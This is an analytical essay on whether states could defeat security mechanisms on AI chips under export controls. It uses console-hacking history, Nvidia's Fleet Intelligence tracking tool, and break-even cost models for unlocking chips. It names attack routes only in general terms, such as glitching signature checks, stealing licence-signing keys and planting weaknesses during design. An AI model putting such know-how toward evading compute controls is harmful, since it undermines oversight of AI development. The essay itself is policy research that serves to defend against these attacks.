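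Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the Act would let companies choose between site inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chips. If so, a company could comply without adding anything to the chip. The Act would not require licences or enclosures, or give anyone a way to switch off a diverted chip. Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have operating licences.

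The semiconductor industry's trade association opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, but Nvidia did not confirm this.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement. Companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia had already made the tool a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia.

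Fleet Intelligence is an open-source program that customers install on their servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) ("Nvidia Fleet Intelligence mandatory for foreign neoclouds"), it sends readings to Nvidia and, on the two newest generations of chips, confirms cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, had not disclosed any penalties.

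Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 processors in November 2026. By one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023 alone. Chips also work without the program, so someone who wants to hide them can leave it off. Those chips then disappear from Nvidia's records, but their absence helps only if somebody looks for them.

Console hacking therefore has little bearing on the Act or on Nvidia's requirement as they stand. It is much more relevant to licences and to any location check that depends on a private key inside the chip.

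### The argument from hobbyists to states

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Hobbyists broke protections comparable to the ones proposed for AI chips.
2. A state has at least the hobbyists' skill, access and motive.
3. So a state that started at the same time would break such a protection no later than the hobbyists did.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion only sets an upper limit on how long a chip would hold out against a state, and that limit is often too high to be useful. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at about three years. The Xbox One lasted twelve years, so its record is compatible with a state breaking a similar chip in its first month or long after it is obsolete. Of the seven consoles in the comparison that have been on sale for at least three years, only the original Xbox and the Switch had an unrepairable break in their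 first three years.

However, a state has no reason to delay its attack. In the five cases with usable figures, the attackers' own work took between five weeks and about two years, all shorter than an AI chip's working life. A state that started on delivery day with equally capable people might have most of the chip's useful life left after breaking its protection. The sample favours attackers because it leaves out everyone who gave up, and some of the five built on others' published research. These figures are still a better guide to how long a determined attacker would need than the time between a device's release and its defeat.

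### Are the protections comparable?

AI chips and consoles use many of the same parts. A licence check depends on a chain of trust, a signature check and a secret or counter that the owner can't change. Petrie and Aarne describe glitching the signature check as the most common physical attack on this kind of start-up protection, and attackers used much the same method to defeat the Xbox 360.

Other security chips, as a group, have done no better than consoles. Baker and colleagues call the chips' record "mixed at best". In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this type in 2024. But iPhones have become much harder to hack since the mid-2010s.

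The iPhone is the best evidence that a company can protect a mass-market device from its owner. But the security researcher Rohlf (2024) thinks we can learn little from it about export controls, because a state would invest far more in unlocking AI chips than anyone has spent on unlocking phones. The rewards companies offer for reporting flaws are also small by comparison. According to Baker and colleagues, they rarely exceed $100,000 for even a critical hardware flaw, about the price of three or four AI chips.

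The console record doesn't show how well tamper-responding enclosures work, because none of the consoles had a barrier that destroyed its keys when someone opened it. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the four modules with the highest American security rating. Researchers extracted a key from an older IBM module by exploiting its software, without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne still expect that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is difficult to estimate. The first premise is therefore well supported for a licence check on existing chips but almost untested for a chip in a good enclosure.

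### Do states have the skill, access and motive?

A state can employ far more people than any console-hacking group. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working on a secret attempt, or thousands if the state did not mind other countries knowing. But console hackers could build on one another's published work, and a state attacking AI chips would find much less published work to build on.

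Export controls limit states' access to AI chips but don't prevent it. Smugglers have moved consignments of as many as 10,000 graphics processors, according to an expert cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A state that ruined 100 chips at $30,000 each while developing an attack would lose $3 million, which is trivial for a national programme.

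A state's motive to defeat the mechanism is less certain, because the state wants computing power and may find an easier way to get it. Rohlf points out that an adversary will take the easiest option, so the mechanism has to be on every chip that is powerful enough to matter. A state might buy older chips without it, make its own chips, or rent computing power in another country. The Commerce Department introduced rules on remote access in November 2026 partly to prevent such renting.

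While such routes stay open, a state may not try to break the protection, and outsiders could easily mistake its lack of interest for good security. The four years before the PlayStation 3 was broken may have given a similarly false impression.

Console hackers wanted people to know what they had done, whereas a state that is pretending to comply has to keep its success secret for as long as it uses the chips. O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Minimally adversarial attackers spend little and are very wary of being caught. Covert attackers spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery, and open attackers don't care who finds out. Hobbyists resemble open attackers with very small budgets. Their record is therefore a fair basis for an upper limit on how long a restriction would hold against a state that breaks it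 openly, but it is much weaker evidence of how long a state could cheat in secret.

### Why consoles may understate the danger

Microsoft's $600 target for the Xbox One was not meant to stop attackers with a laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes for imaging chips and ion-beam machines for altering them are getting cheaper. Chip makers also need ways to inspect and modify their own products when something goes wrong, and attackers can use the same methods.

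Insiders also matter more when the attacker is a state. Rohlf would assume a state will target the source code and the engineers' own computers. If the state stole the key that signs operating licences, it could approve any chip without touching the hardware, much as anyone with Sony's signing key could approve software. Intruders took source code from Nvidia in 2022.

Console makers gave customers no part in making the locks on their devices, but under an international agreement, a state that owns AI chips might help design the mechanism that restricts them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could use its role in designing or manufacturing that mechanism to introduce a subtle weakness and exploit it later.

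A state would also keep quiet about a break. Nintendo fixed the Switch's boot ROM in new consoles within months because the flaw became public. A chip company that does not know about a flaw will keep making chips that have it, possibly for several generations.

Recovery would be expensive even after discovery. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

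### Why consoles may overstate it

The price of an AI chip leaves much more room for security than the price of a console. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with strong political support. On a $30,000 chip, those increases would be $300–$600, $1,500, and $6,000, and even the smallest is about what a whole Switch cost.

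Updates could be harder to avoid on an AI chip than on a console. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor might require new firmware every three months and stop the AI chip if the firmware isn't installed. These updates would end attacks that depend on a bug that new firmware can fix. They would not recover a chip whose guarantee processor an attacker already controlled, or repair a mistake in permanent boot code.

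Data centres are also easier to watch than living rooms. They are large, employ many people and often have cameras, and an agreement could give inspectors the right to enter.

A tamper-responsive enclosure might defeat most cheap physical attacks, including many of the soldered modchips that console hackers relied on. But it is hard to make one that data-centre operators will accept. When Meta trained a large model on 16,000 Nvidia chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Technicians need to reach faulty parts, and an enclosure that nobody may open makes that harder.

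False alarms would be another problem. If each enclosure wrongly detected an attack once in a hundred years, 100,000 chips would produce 1,000 false alarms a year. If each one destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $30 million a year, about 1% of what the chips cost. A company might accept that loss under a treaty, but a state might fear that someone could trigger the mechanism deliberately. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

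### Tamper evidence and tamper resistance

How hard a mechanism is to build depends heavily on whether it has to stop an attack or only reveal it. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice an attack afterwards. They call it tamper-resistant if it makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not for all the relevant ones, and tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker can defeat it.

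Tamper evidence is enough if inspectors can visit and the owner would suffer from being caught. Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for verifying past use, because a state that altered many chips would risk discovery. Tamper evidence doesn't help once a state decides to break an agreement openly, since it can refuse the inspection and keep the chips running. Enforcing a promise about future use therefore requires a mechanism that disables the chip before an attacker can remove the restriction.

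Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a state has altered a share *a* of its chips, and an inspector picks *n* at random and recognises an altered one with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *aq*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose the state has 10,000 chips and has altered 2,800. If the inspector always recognises tampering, checking ten chips gives a 96% chance of finding it. If he recognises it only half the time, the chance falls to 78%, but checking thirty chips raises it to 99%. Even mediocre seals can therefore make large-scale cheating risky. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that experts can apparently defeat Cold War seals, but probably not on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without someone noticing.

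If the state needs to open only one chip, an inspector who checks 100 of the 10,000 has just a 1% chance of picking it. One chip may be enough to steal a secret stored in it or to find a software flaw that works on all the others. The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses at random. A state could also report a few altered chips as lost to keep them from being inspected.

### When unlocking chips pays for itself

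Let *F* again be the cost of developing an attack and *c* the cost of applying it to one chip, and suppose that each unlocked chip is worth *v* more to the state than a locked one. Unlocking *N* chips brings in *vN* and costs *F* + *cN*, so the attack breaks even when

*N* = *F* / (*v* − *c*)

With illustrative values of *F* = $50 million, *c* = $2,000 and *v* = $20,000, the break-even point is 50,000,000 / 18,000, or about 2,800 chips. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would not have repaid the cost, but one of the large smuggled consignments would have repaid it more than three times over.

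Assuming an *F* of $50 million favors the defender, because it is 125 times the rough estimate of $400,000 for the work that defeated the Xbox One's boot ROM. If an AI chip were only as hard to break as that console, the state would recover its investment after 23 chips.

| Design | *F* | *c* | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $50 million | $2,000 | About 2,800 |
| One software flaw opens every chip | $50 million | Almost nothing | 2,500 |
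| Twice as expensive to develop an attack | $100 million | $2,000 | About 5,600 |
| Separate, difficult work on each chip | $50 million | $15,000 | 10,000 |
| Even more work on each chip | $50 million | $19,000 | 50,000 |
| Work on each chip costs as much as the gain | Any | $20,000 | Never |

Doubling *F* only doubles the number of chips needed for the attack to pay. Raising *c* has a much greater effect as *c* approaches *v*, and once *c* reaches *v*, the attack never pays. At the scale of the most advanced AI projects, which use more than 100,000 chips, the state would still profit even if *c* were $19,000.

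A different key in each chip raises *c* only if each key is hard to extract and must be extracted separately. If the same software bug reveals the key on any chip, each extraction costs almost nothing. Even manual work may not be enough of an obstacle. If a technician needs a day for each chip, 40 technicians can unlock 10,000 chips in a year of 250 working days. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres, so factories have already modified processors in large numbers.

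A tamper response adds the risk of losing the chip. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed, and suppose each failure destroys a locked chip that was still worth *w* to the state. The number of attempts needed to break even is then

*F* / (*sv* − (1 − *s*)*w* − *c*)

If *w* is $10,000 and three-quarters of attempts succeed, the state needs about 4,800 attempts to recover its costs. If half succeed, it needs about 16,700. If 40% succeed, the expected gain from each attempt is zero, so the state never recovers its costs. An enclosure that fails fairly often can therefore still make an attack unprofitable, provided the attacker can't improve its success rate with practice.

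Delay reduces the gain as well. If a chip loses its value evenly over three years and the state takes two years to develop the attack, *v* falls from $20,000 to about $6,700 and the break-even number rises to about 10,700 chips. O'Gara and colleagues make the same argument for what they call planned obsolescence, since attackers might have to start again with each new generation. They also suggest using several designs. If chips came in four versions, each of which needed its own $50 million attack, the state would have to unlock about 11,100 chips in total to break even on all four. But it could concentrate on the version that was easiest to break or buy.

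The model is least reliable where *v* represents strategic value. A government that believes AI will decide a military contest may be willing to pay well above the market price. If *v* is $100,000, the break-even number is only 625, even with a *c* of $20,000. The defender must then rely on the risk of discovery or on a tamper response that leaves few working chips.

### What the researchers recommend

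Rohlf reached a similar conclusion about cost in 2024. He compared these mechanisms to copy protection and argued that they must be extremely expensive to defeat, and that the attacker must face that expense again for each additional chip. A general software flaw would make every chip cheap to unlock, so he thought an implementation would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value. The model supports his focus on cost per chip. "Nearly perfect" is probably too strict a standard for a mechanism that only has to reveal large-scale cheating, but it is reasonable for a licence meant to restrain a state that no longer allows inspections.

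*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was more optimistic. It found many of the necessary features in existing chips but warned that companies had not usually designed them to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. It recommended hardening these features first. Meanwhile, the government could use early licences as an extra precaution on exports to risky destinations. It could then require tamper-evident chips where inspections were possible and work towards tamper-proofing later. CNAS estimated that adequate security would take leading companies between 18 months and four years. It also proposed public prizes for finding flaws, which would provide some of the scrutiny that consoles received from hobbyists.

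Almost three years later, the Act and Nvidia's requirement cover only chip location. This fits CNAS's staged approach, as long as nobody treats the location data as protection against a state that physically controls the chips.

O'Gara and colleagues want several defences that monitor one another, so that an attacker cannot study and defeat each one separately. They also want researchers to retest existing components, because many were designed for a different threat. The Switch's recovery mode is an example of the danger of relying on such components.

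Petrie and Aarne think a system is secure enough if breaking it would not be worthwhile for most states, and Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. The standard is sensible, but the precedent that Petrie and Aarne offer for it, the Biological Weapons Convention, is discouraging because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty.

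Baker and colleagues doubt that security features inside AI chips will be strong enough without a major effort, which could extend to replacing millions of chips. These features share a chip with hardware that companies design for speed and are under pressure to release quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest separate monitoring devices that record the data passing between chips or measure power use. These devices could be simpler than an AI chip, both sides could inspect them, and they would fit some hardware already in use. But outside measurements give a less complete picture, and an owner might disguise the chips' work, as miners did to avoid Nvidia's limiter.

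Separate hardware might also make recovery cheaper, because the parties could replace a flawed monitoring device and keep the AI chip, as broadcasters replaced cards and left the set-top boxes in place. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a new built-in security feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware from the most advanced AI work, counting from when the manufacturer starts developing the feature.

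Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people rather than hardware, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. Unlocking thousands of chips would take dozens of technicians, and any of them might talk. It is unclear how often that would happen in a state that punishes informants. But these methods need no new chips, so they could start before any of the hardware is ready.
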